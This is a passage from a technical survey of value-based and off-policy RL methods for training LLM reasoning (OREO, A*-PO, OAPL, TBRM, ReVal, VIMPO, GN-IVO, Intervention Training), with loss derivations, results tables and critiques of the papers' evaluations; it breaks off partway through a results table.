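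The equation also assumes that a token has only one possible result. If a tool can return different outputs to the same call, the value depends on which one it returns, and the condition holds only on average over those outputs. Zhang derives a token-level version whose gradient remains valid in this case.

### OREO

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, introduced OREO, an early method that learns the optimal value at every prefix. It trains a value network $V_\phi$ alongside the policy $\pi_\theta$, using a fixed set of solutions with known outcomes. Writing $\ell_i$ for $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at token $i$, the loss for the value network is

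$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac1T\sum_t\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \beta\sum_{i\ge t}\ell_i\Big)^2.$$

The policy's loss uses the same difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \frac1T\sum_t\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \beta\,\ell_t + \mathrm{sg}\Big[\beta\sum_{i>t}\ell_i\Big]\Big)^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

The symbol sg marks the bracketed term as a constant when taking the gradient. Without it, a late token would appear in the terms for all the earlier prefixes and get a much larger gradient than an early one. The last term adds a small direct penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

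At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every $\ell_i$ is zero and the value network learns the average outcome in the data, which is 0.25 in the eight-rollout example. The network's estimate can reach the optimal value of 0.477 only as the policy moves towards $\pi^*$.

OREO assigns credit less precisely than the one-token equation would, because both of its losses use the summed version. At the start of training, the policy update for a token is proportional to $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the advantage at $\lambda = 1$, so the correct first step in the counting problem would again get −0.5. OREO's gain over a whole-rollout method is that it has a separate baseline at every prefix.

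OREO did better than two common ways of using stored solutions. Rejection sampling trains the model to imitate only the successful ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one better and one worse. Subtracting one solution's whole-rollout condition from the other's removes $V^*$, so DPO needs no value estimate, but it requires pairs and compares only whole solutions. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks, and its "unseen" tasks take place in environments absent from the training data. All figures are percentages.

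| Model and test | Supervised start | Rejection sampling | DPO | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 73.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| MiniCPM 2B, ALFWorld seen | 62.9 | 79.3 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| MiniCPM 2B, ALFWorld unseen | 67.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 79.1 |

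The largest gain was on unseen household tasks, where OREO completed 13 more of the 134 tasks than DPO did. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to learning from failures, which rejection sampling discards. On seen tasks, OREO completed only two more of the 140 tasks than rejection sampling did. When they collected new solutions with the updated model and trained again, OREO was still improving in the third round, while rejection sampling had begun to level off.

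The mathematics results are harder to credit to the method itself. Wang and colleagues also reimplemented DQO, a nearly identical algorithm derived differently. With the small model and the same data, DQO scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH. OREO's lead over DQO is about as large as its lead over rejection sampling, so implementation details may matter as much as the choice between OREO and rejection sampling.

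The value network can also guide the model when it answers new problems. Wang and colleagues keep $B$ partial solutions, have the model generate $B$ possible next steps for each, and retain the $B$ candidates with the highest values. Compared with always choosing the most likely token, this search with $B = 7$ increased accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. It also used far more compute than that baseline, because the model generates 49 candidates for each step. On ALFWorld, the model proposed several actions and took the one with the highest value. Most of the benefit came from the first five proposals.

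### One value per problem

*A\*-PO* gets rid of the value network by estimating $V^*$ only for the bare problem. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, observed that $V^*(x)$ is an average over the reference policy's rollouts, so it can be computed before training begins. The method has two stages:

1. The reference policy writes eight rollouts for each problem. Their rewards give an estimate $\hat V^*(x)$ with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, exactly as in the example above.
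2. The current policy writes one rollout per problem, and training minimises

$$\Big(\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \big(R(y) - \hat V^*(x)\big)\Big)^2, \qquad \beta_2 = 0.001.$$

The method uses two values of $\beta$ because a small $\beta_2$ lets the policy move far from the reference, while a larger $\beta_1$ gives a smoother estimate. With $\beta_1 = 0.001$, two correct rollouts out of eight would give an estimate of 0.999. One correct rollout or seven would give almost the same estimate, and a correct answer would get an advantage close to zero. However, with two values, the loss no longer has $\pi^*$ for either $\beta$ as its exact solution.

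The theory requires the reference policy to have some minimum chance of solving every problem. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight rollouts all fail in 66% of cases, and the estimated value is then zero instead of 0.139. In one test, removing problems that were never solved in eight attempts cut training time by 28%, and accuracy was slightly higher.

The second stage of A\*-PO is on-policy, although its loss could also be computed on stored rollouts. The loss gradient is proportional to $(R - \hat V^* - \beta_2\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is REINFORCE with $\hat V^*$ as the baseline and a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. On fresh rollouts, a better $\hat V^*$ therefore mainly reduces noise. This may explain why results improved as $\beta_1$ was lowered to about 1/8. The policy's mean success rate soon rises above the reference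 policy's, and a smaller $\beta_1$ raises $\hat V^*$ closer to that new rate.

The main advantage of A\*-PO is speed. On MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 11 hours including the first stage, compared with about 20 for both PPO and GRPO. It scored 76.2% on 500 test problems, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. With the two smaller models, A\*-PO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other. In a test with solutions of up to about 16,000 tokens, A\*-PO took 49 hours and averaged 21.6% on competition problems, while GRPO took 90 hours and averaged 21.0%. But GRPO used groups of only two in the MATH experiments, which makes its baseline very noisy, so those accuracy comparisons are probably biased in favor of A\*-PO.

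### OAPL and very stale rollouts

OAPL applies the same loss to stale data. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use the policy that generated the rollouts as the reference, instead of keeping the original model as the reference throughout. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current policy's weights to the system that generates rollouts.
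2. Generate groups of eight rollouts per problem and store them with the probabilities used during generation.
3. Estimate $\hat V^*$ from each group with $\beta_1 = 1$, and train the policy on the squared loss with $\beta_2 = 0.001$.
4. After $L$ updates, empty the buffer and start again.

Emptying the buffer ensures that all the rollouts used for each estimate come from the same policy. Storing the generation probabilities makes the reference policy exactly the one that produced the text.

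Even a $\beta_2$ as small as 0.001 can restrain the policy, because the penalty applies to the log-probability of the whole rollout. With two correct rollouts out of eight and $\beta_1 = 1$, $\hat V^*$ is 0.357, so the loss stops pushing a wrong rollout down once its log-probability has fallen by 357. Over 10,000 tokens, that is an average fall of about 3.5% in each token's probability, whereas PPO's clipping takes effect only once a token's probability has changed by 20%.

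Ritter and colleagues used OAPL with $L = 50$ to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and compared it with GRPO, which used importance ratios and a lag of at most one. OAPL was more accurate on all three sets of competition problems, whether the models had one, five or ten attempts. Its outputs also stayed varied, while GRPO's became much more uniform. Training remained stable at $L = 100$, far beyond Bai and colleagues' cut-off of 16. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because the researchers searched over its two betas but report no similar search for GRPO, and they used each run's best test score.

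In the more extreme programming experiment, the researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model, generated eight solutions per problem, removed the problems with no correct solution, and trained for about 400 updates without refreshing the data. They then generated a second set of solutions for 4,000 problems and trained on it four times. On 279 programming problems, the resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 rollouts and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early rollouts count as half. The researchers again used the test problems to select the best checkpoint, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so the reduction in rollouts is better supported than any gain in accuracy.

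*KARL* (2026) describes how Databricks used OAPL on a larger scale to train search agents based on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Two rounds of generation and training raised the average score on six search benchmarks from 52.6 to 58.9. Most of the gain came from the two benchmarks that the training tasks were modelled on, where the average rose from 55.4 to 69.4. On the other four, it rose from 51.2 to 53.7. Databricks did not run GRPO for comparison, so the results show that OAPL works at this scale but not that it works better than GRPO.

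KARL also departs from the optimality condition on long tasks. When an agent summarises its history and continues from the summary, training splits the rollout at that point and gives every segment the full advantage, $R - \hat V^*(x)$. Under the soft Bellman equation, each segment should get only the change in optimal value between its start and end. Five segments therefore receive five times the total the condition requires, in equal shares regardless of which segments mattered.

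### A fragile baseline

On stale data, an error in $\hat V^*$ changes the policy that the loss favours. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) shows that small groups produce a systematic error. The loss sets a target probability for every rollout, and the targets are consistent only if they add up to one. When $\hat V^*$ comes from a finite group, the targets, averaged over the possible groups, add up to less than one. For a 25% success rate, groups of four and a very small $\beta$, the sum is only about 0.63. Since the policy's probabilities must add up to one, the policy concentrates on high-reward rollouts even more strongly than $\pi^*$ does.

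Sakhi and colleagues argue that the two betas in OAPL work because a large $\beta_1$ moves the estimate back towards the group mean. They replace both with a single $\beta$ and use the advantage $R - \bar R + \beta$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. The added $\beta$ lowers the baseline, as in the analysis by Cao and colleagues, and keeps the policy closer to the stored data. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this version stayed stable at lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, while OAPL with a single $\beta$ became unstable and also collapsed at small values of $\beta$. Ritter and colleagues' stable runs are consistent with this result because they used two betas and larger groups. Together, the results mean that the optimality condition alone doesn't explain OAPL's success.

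*Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the optimal value by penalising divergence at each token and using the generating policy's ordinary advantages. These add up to $R - V(x)$ over a response, so the method only needs to estimate $V(x)$, for which it can use the mean reward on the problem. The exact loss recovers the correct update for every token, but the practical version gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, as GRPO does, and differs from GRPO only in weighting and clipping. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 50.5% on three years of AIME problems, 11.0 points above a version of GRPO and 3.1 above the best of four alternatives.

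### What the second network buys

In principle, A\*-PO and OAPL do not need separate values to treat steps correctly. If a policy satisfies the whole-rollout condition on every possible rollout, it equals $\pi^*$, so it also satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every token. The false claim in the counting problem would end up a third as likely, even though the loss does not treat it separately. Such a policy is hard to learn from limited data. On any one rollout, both methods treat all the tokens alike, as GRPO does, so they need many rollouts to separate good steps from bad ones.

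OREO's value network supplies a baseline at each prefix, which can reduce the number of rollouts needed. The best evidence that this helps is an ablation in which accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the policy loss only at the start of each solution. Applying it once per reasoning step worked about as well as applying it once per token. These tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and short solutions, where values are easier to learn than over tens of thousands of tokens. OREO also requires the usual extra memory and training compute for a second network.

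None of these papers compares OREO with A\*-PO or OAPL. For long solutions and very stale data, OAPL has the stronger record, as long as the baseline stays close to the group mean. OREO is more attractive when the stored data is fixed, failures are informative and the value network will also guide search. Even then, a team can train the policy first and the value network later. In *KARL*, a 4-billion-parameter value model trained on the finished agent's rollouts raised the score on one search benchmark from 59.6 to 70.4 with 17 parallel searches. A team could also read the values from the policy's own logits, which would give an estimate at every token without a second network.

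## Using the model's own probabilities as the value function

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Some methods treat the logits as action values, so one network serves as both policy and value function. These methods avoid the memory and compute of a separate critic, and they can train on old rollouts without importance ratios, like the losses in the previous section. It is less clear how much value information the logits contain.

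### Logits as action values

Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the logit of token $a$ at prefix $s$. By the definition of softmax,

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s), \qquad V_\theta(s) = \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q_\theta(s,a')}.$$

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form. Dividing the soft Bellman equation by $\beta$ and rearranging it gives

$$\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) = \Big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + \tfrac1\beta V^*(s_{t+1})\Big] - \tfrac1\beta V^*(s_t).$$

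If the logits equal the term in brackets, the network is the best policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the optimal value divided by $\beta$.

Adding 10 to every logit at a prefix raises $V_\theta$ by 10 without changing any probability. Pretraining only fits the probabilities, so it leaves the overall level of the logits arbitrary. Reading that level as a value is an extra assumption, which holds only if reinforcement learning trains the level to match the value.

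*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft action-value function for some reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that pretraining therefore builds a reward for logical consistency into the logits. The first result holds for any logits, so it doesn't support the second. We can always define a token's reward as $Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_{t+1})$, which makes the soft Bellman equation hold by construction. If the value after the last token is zero, these rewards add up to $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + V_\theta(s_0)$ over a solution $y$ to problem $x$. The implied reward thus ranks solutions by how likely the model is to write them, and a common mistake gets a higher reward than a correct solution the model rarely writes.

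### TBRM

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, turned this reading of the logits into a training method, TBRM. For each token, the soft Bellman equation gives a residual, which is the difference between the logit and the value it should have:

$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \frac{r_t}{\beta} - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) - V_\theta(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $r_t$ is zero except at the last token, where it is $R$. The classical approach squares each residual and adds up the squares. TBRM adds up the residuals first and squares the total, so the intermediate values cancel:

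$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBRM}} = \Big(V_\theta(s_0) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{R}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

This loss is nearly the same as the one in A\*-PO and OAPL, but its baseline comes from the logits at the end of the problem statement instead of from sampled rewards, so one rollout per problem is enough.

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the best policy even on data from other policies. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the trained policy's shortfall is at most

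$$\sqrt{T\,C\Big(\beta^2\varepsilon + \frac{T^2 d}{N}\Big)},$$

where $T$ is the length of a rollout, $N$ the number of rollouts, $d$ the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the distance from the lowest possible loss. The factor $C$ is larger when the data covers the model's possible policies poorly. The proof also assumes that the logits are bounded and smooth in the parameters, and that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the optimal logits.

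According to the paper, $C$ depends on mismatches at single states, which avoids the exponential growth of whole-rollout importance weights. That helps in a board game, where many sequences of moves lead to the same position. In a language model the state is the entire prefix, so at the last token a mismatch at a single state is a mismatch over the whole rollout. $C$ is therefore at least the variance of the rollout's importance weight, which was about 21,000 in the earlier example with 1,000 tokens and ratios 10% above or below 1. Even with perfect coverage, the bound drops below 1 only with more than $T^3 d$ rollouts. The theorem confirms that the loss has the right target, but it is little help in estimating how much data training needs.

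The experiments used two models specialised in mathematics, rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens and $\beta = 0.002$. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six mathematics tests.

| Model | PPO, 1 rollout | TBRM, 1 rollout | GRPO, 4 rollouts | TBRM, 4 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

The gains are small but consistent. On the larger model, single-rollout TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO. It trained 3.1 times faster than GRPO but scored 1.3 points lower. All the runs trained on fresh rollouts, so they did not test the claim that TBRM can learn from old ones.

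### ReVal's objection and repair

Wang, Li and colleagues added a replay buffer to this approach in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (March 2026). Their method, ReVal, also corrects what they see as a flaw in TBRM's loss. If every reward is zero, the best policy is the reference policy, so training should not change a model that starts there. They call this property calibrated initialisation.

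At the start of training with zero rewards, TBRM's loss on every rollout is $V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)^2$, which is positive because the level of the logits is arbitrary. If that level is 20, training can reduce the loss by making the sampled text less likely. When Wang and colleagues ran TBRM with all rewards fixed at zero, the policy moved away from the reference and did not return.

They also incorrectly state that the reference policy is not TBRM's optimum in this case. A loss of zero on every rollout requires $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-V_\theta(s_0)}$. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so $V_\theta(s_0)$ must be zero and the two policies must be equal. The problem arises during training, which disturbs the probabilities while the level is still wrong. At $\beta = 0.002$, a level of 20 has the same effect as lowering every reward by 0.04, so the disturbance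 is small compared with the signal from a correct answer.

The repair is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. ReVal adds $V_{\text{ref}}(s_t) - V_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})$ to the reward for each token, and over a rollout these terms sum to $V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)$. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVal}} = \Big(V_\theta(s_0) - V_{\text{ref}}(s_0) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{R}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

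At the start of training, the two values cancel and the log-ratio is zero, so a rollout with zero reward has zero loss. Only changes in the level now affect the loss, so the arbitrary starting level no longer matters.

### Reusing rollouts

In each round of the main experiments, the policy generates eight rollouts for each of 128 problems, or 1,024 in total. They go into a buffer that holds the most recent 5,120 rollouts. ReVal then makes one update on the new batch and one on 1,024 rollouts drawn from the buffer. Each rollout stays in the buffer for five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of being drawn in each, so training uses it about twice on average, including the update on the new batch. Rollouts are never more than about ten updates old, compared with 50 to 100 updates in OAPL's mathematics experiments.

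Wang and colleagues first tested heavier reuse by training on a single problem at a time, with up to eight updates per round. The model initially solved the three test problems 10%, 40% and 68% of the time, and ReVal reached a 95% success rate on them 3.6, 4.1 and 5.2 times sooner than GRPO. On the hardest problem, ReVal took nine steps and GRPO took 33. If a step is one round of generation, nine rounds with eight updates each make 72 updates, so reuse reduced the amount of generation but required more updates. They say the advantage grows with difficulty, but the speedups are smaller on harder problems. Training on one problem also measures how quickly a model learns a particular answer, which may not predict how well it learns to solve new problems.

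The main experiments trained two models for 650 rounds. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 34.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.7 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

Without GPQA, ReVal's lead over GRPO shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8 points on the smaller model and from 1.2 to 0.7 on the larger one. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, yet the 7B model scored 20.4% with GRPO and 24.8% with ReVal. That gain may come from answering in the required format more often, rather than from better reasoning.

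TBRM did worse than GRPO here, although it did better in its developers' own experiments on the same 7B model. ReVal's lead over TBRM combines the effects of the corrected loss and the replay buffer, plus centred rewards and reference resets on the 7B model. Testing TBRM with the same buffer would have helped to separate these effects.

With one rollout per problem on the smaller model, ReVal reached top performance in about 6.2 hours, roughly 18% less time than GRPO's 7.5. It needed 470 rounds of generation instead of 580. GRPO is a weak baseline here because a single rollout leaves no group mean to subtract. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to eight updates per round, each taking 2.8 seconds. But seven extra updates per round would have brought ReVal's total to about 8.6 hours, longer than GRPO's. The reported time is much more consistent with one extra update per round.

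### Choosing beta

ReVal's update depends on the residual

$$\delta = \frac{R}{\beta} - \Big(V_\theta(s_0) - V_{\text{ref}}(s_0) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

At the start of training, a correct answer has a residual of $1/\beta$, so its log-probability must rise by that amount to bring the residual to zero. At $\beta = 0.002$ this is 500 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Spread evenly over 5,000 tokens, that is 0.1 nats per token, which makes each token about 10% more likely. A shorter solution needs a larger $\beta$ to keep the increase per token the same.

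| Model and typical length | β | Rise for a correct answer (nats) | Per token | Change in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 5,000 tokens | 0.002 | 500 | 0.1 | × 1.11 |
| 7B, 600 tokens | 0.2 | 5 | 0.008 | × 1.01 |
| 7B, 600 tokens | 0.02 | 50 | 0.08 | × 1.09 |
| 7B, 600 tokens | 0.002 | 500 | 0.83 | × 2.30 |

Wang and colleagues chose the settings in the first and third rows, which imply nearly the same change per token. On the 7B model, the policy stayed close to the reference at $\beta = 0.2$ but drifted much further at 0.002, and they warn that such drift can end in collapse. A sensible first value of $\beta$ is one for which $1/\beta$ divided by the typical length is about 0.1. This is not a strict limit, since Yuan and colleagues trained the same 7B model successfully at $\beta = 0.002$ without replay.

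### Wrong answers and reference resets

A wrong answer has $R = 0$, so as long as $V_\theta(s_0)$ stays close to $V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)$, its residual is minus the log-ratio. The update then pulls the answer's probability back to what it was under the reference policy, which means raising it if training has already made the wrong answer less likely, and lowering it if training has made the answer more likely.

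The exact solution heavily penalises wrong answers. For a problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time, the optimal value at $\beta = 0.002$ is $500 + \log 0.25 = 498.6$ in units of $\beta$. Once $V_\theta(s_0)$ has risen by that much, the log-probability of a correct answer has to increase by only 1.4 nats over the whole rollout, which makes it four times as likely, while that of a wrong answer has to decrease by 498.6 nats. The model would have to learn this large shift in its logits separately for every problem.

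The logits apparently don't learn each problem's value well enough. Wang and colleagues compared three rewards on the 7B model: 0 and 1, −1 and +1, and the 0/1 reward minus the group mean. The centred reward worked best, while −1 and +1 could make results worse than 0 and 1. If the logits had learned the right value for each problem, subtracting the group mean would have made no difference, because the learned value would have fallen by the same amount. With two correct rollouts out of eight and $\beta = 0.02$, centring gives correct answers a starting residual of +37.5 and wrong ones −12.5, so failures affect the first update. Sakhi and colleagues' results on OAPL also favoured a baseline close to the group mean. But centring requires several rollouts per problem, which loses the convenience of needing only one.

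A small experiment with a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown supports the same conclusion. Subtracting the mean residual of the other rollouts in the group raised TBRM's peak accuracy during training from 61% to 73%. However, first-attempt accuracy in testing was 56% after 100 steps, compared with 55% for plain TBRM, and fell to 46% by step 150.

The value term is still useful. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the loss but kept the centred reward, training was unstable at $\beta = 0.02$, with gradient norms of around 10,000, while ReVal remained stable under the same conditions. The logits may absorb part of the error shared by a problem's rollouts, even if they change too slowly to provide the whole baseline.

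As training makes correct solutions more likely, their log-ratios grow and their residuals shrink, so learning slows. With a fixed reference, the 7B model's accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the log-ratios to zero and restores the learning signal. Resetting every 200 steps worked better than every 50 or 400. In the run with the 400-step interval, accuracy rose noticeably around the reset at step 400.

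Each reset also weakens the overall penalty. In the exact solution, every period multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, so four periods at $\beta = 0.02$ have the same effect as one at 0.005. A team that resets the reference therefore can't rely on the nominal $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the original model. It also has to recompute the reference probabilities of any rollouts still in the buffer.

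### Where step-level credit could come from

Wang and colleagues describe ReVal as combining stepwise signals with the final outcome. The stepwise signals disappear when the loss adds up the residuals before squaring. The published gradient of the loss is

$$-2\,\delta\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

so every token of a rollout gets the same multiplier, as in GRPO.

This formula leaves out the gradient of $V_\theta(s_0)$, but including it would not help with credit. The sum of $V_\theta(s_0)$ and the first token's log-probability is simply that token's logit, so the missing term affects only the first position. (It does matter for learning the baseline. Yuan and colleagues construct a two-action example in which training gets stuck at a poor policy if it holds this value fixed during each round.)

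The logits at later prefixes do not become values either. Adding 100 to every logit at one of these prefixes would leave both the policy and the loss unchanged, so the data do not determine the level of the logits there. We therefore cannot judge from the level of a trained ReVal model's logits whether a half-written solution is promising.

Step-level credit could still emerge over many rollouts, because when successful and failed rollouts share a step, their updates to it partly cancel. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measures how much better a token is than the alternatives at the same prefix. It finds that successive updates increasingly separate the high-value tokens they boost from the low-value ones they suppress. But GRPO benefits from the same process, so cancellation does not explain why ReVal would assign credit better than GRPO. Replay only repeats comparisons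 between existing rollouts. ReVal's gains are therefore better evidence that reusing data helps than that ReVal assigns credit more finely.

The exact solution does contain step-level values, though in the log-ratios instead of the level of the logits. Adding up the soft Bellman equation from the problem to prefix $s_t$ gives

$$V^*(s_t) = V^*(s_0) + \beta\sum_{i<t}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

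For the counting problem, this sum would recover the changes in optimal value calculated in the previous section. But before training reaches the optimum, the log-ratios reflect every change in the policy, including style. *Se-DPO* (2026) adds that token-level credit from log-ratios is not unique, because shaping can redistribute it. The credit is also noisy where the reference model is uncertain, because small changes in the policy can change the ratio a lot.

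### VIMPO's token-level signal

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, published in June 2026, use log-ratios to give each token its own advantage. PRIME used similar ratios from a separate scorer, whereas VIMPO takes them from the policy itself. It defines the advantage of a token as

$$\hat A_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t),$$

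where $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ is the divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. This is the average log-ratio under the current policy, so the advantages average to zero over the policy's possible tokens. The derivation uses the ordinary value, which excludes future penalties, instead of the soft value.

Training minimises two losses together. The first connects the policy to the outcome:

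$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac12\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t - (R-\bar R)\Big]^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and training treats the KL terms as constants. The second is PPO's clipped loss with the token advantages, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the batch. Its weight is 0.005.

The first loss again gives every token of a rollout the same multiplier. In the second, the multiplier differs between tokens but does not include the reward. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 and reduced the other tokens in proportion. Its advantage is $+0.17\beta$, and each alternative gets $-0.10\beta$, whether or not the rollout succeeded. The second loss therefore reinforces changes that the policy has already made. This speeds up learning if errors have cancelled across rollouts and the changes are mostly good, but it also reinforces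 any token that became more likely by chance. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all these advantages are zero and any information about which steps are good has to come from the first loss.

Kang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with eight fresh rollouts per problem. VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics tests, compared with 37.4% for GRPO, and scored higher on all four. When they flipped a quarter of the rewards at random and trained for 200 steps, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. They suggest that VIMPO tolerates reward errors better because its token advantages don't depend directly on each reward.

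In an ablation, training accuracy rose more slowly over the first 200 steps without the second loss. But the loss also moved the policy much further from the reference and made it produce longer responses, so the gain could come from larger updates instead of better credit assignment. A control with equally large but uniform advantages would help distinguish the two explanations.

The direct evidence on VIMPO's credit assignment comes from a single counting problem, with one correct and one incorrect solution. Kang and colleagues sampled 32 continuations at each of ten points and found that the changes in success rate broadly followed VIMPO's signal. They rescaled both curves to the same range, so the comparison can't show whether the changes match in size. With 32 continuations per point, a change in success rate between two points has a standard error of 0.125 when the rates are near 0.5.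 The main results come from one run per method, and Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's coefficients but did not compare it with a tuned critic-based method. Computing the exact divergence also requires the full next-token distributions of both models, which takes substantial computing resources for long responses.

### Training the value at intermediate prefixes

GN-IVO (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026, *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*) goes further by fitting the log-ratios at intermediate prefixes. It samples a group of solutions, cuts them all after the same randomly chosen number of steps, and adds up each prefix's log-ratios. A softmax over the group turns these totals into shares, and training pushes the shares towards those given by a softmax of the final rewards divided by $\beta$. The optimal value of the problem is the same for every solution in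 the group, so it cancels and training doesn't need to estimate it.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the soft value of every prefix up to a constant. The target for an early prefix is still the outcome of a single continuation, so it is noisy, as it is for a critic trained at $\lambda = 1$. On five mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.4% with GN-IVO, 32.4% with GRPO and 30.3% with OREO. Most of GN-IVO's lead over GRPO came from one more correct answer on a 40-problem test and three more on two years of AIME problems.

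A better test would sample continuations at step boundaries on a few hundred problems and compare the changes in success rate with the log-ratios from GN-IVO, VIMPO and ReVal. Including a model trained with GRPO would show whether the new losses put more step-level information into the probabilities than ordinary training does.

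## Correcting a single reasoning step and training on the correction

When the policy almost never solves a problem, estimating the value of its own text provides little signal. Replacing one step of a failed solution, called an intervention, can still help because it takes the policy to a state it would not have reached by itself.

### Measuring value by replacing a step

Let $s$ be the prefix before a suspect step $a$, and let $a'$ be its replacement. If sampled continuations succeed more often after $a'$ than after $a$, the replacement has the higher value, so the comparison doesn't require a critic. Both sets share the same problem and prefix, so the problem's difficulty affects them equally. This comparison needs samples at only two points, whereas VinePPO samples at every step boundary.

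The size of the difference needs careful reading, because it has two parts:

$$Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) = \big[Q(s,a') - V(s)\big] + \big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the replacement's advantage, and the second is how much the original step lowered the success rate. In the counting problem, the false claim that no number is on both lists lowers the success rate from 0.6 to 0.1. Suppose we replace it with "15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 are on both lists" and the success rate becomes 0.9. The total difference is 0.8, with 0.5 from removing the false claim and 0.3 from the replacement's advantage.

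### Intervention Training

Intervention Training, or InT, applies this idea to problems on which outcome-only training gets no signal. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois released it in January 2026, and *InT* later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The method has six stages:

1. A 4-billion-parameter policy attempts a hard problem and fails.
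2. The same model receives a reference solution and checks its attempt against it step by step. It looks for the first critical error, meaning a false statement or invalid inference that the attempt never corrects.
3. The model writes one replacement step, which sketches the way forward without stating the final answer.
4. The policy samples 32 continuations from the replacement. Training keeps the replacement only if at least one of them is correct.
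5. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, raises the probability of the correct prefix and the replacement step.
6. Ordinary GRPO follows for 400 steps.

The model can often find an error in a solution that it could not have written correctly, because comparing the solution with a reference is easier than solving the problem. These errors tend to come late. In *InT*, Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error after the 50th step in more than 60% of failed solutions (another passage in the paper gives over 70%). Showing the model the opening of a reference solution as a hint therefore cannot directly address many of these errors.

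The main test of the replacements used 334 problems that the policy had not solved in 128 attempts.

| Continuations start from | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The bare problem | 0.098% | 40 |
| The prefix before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
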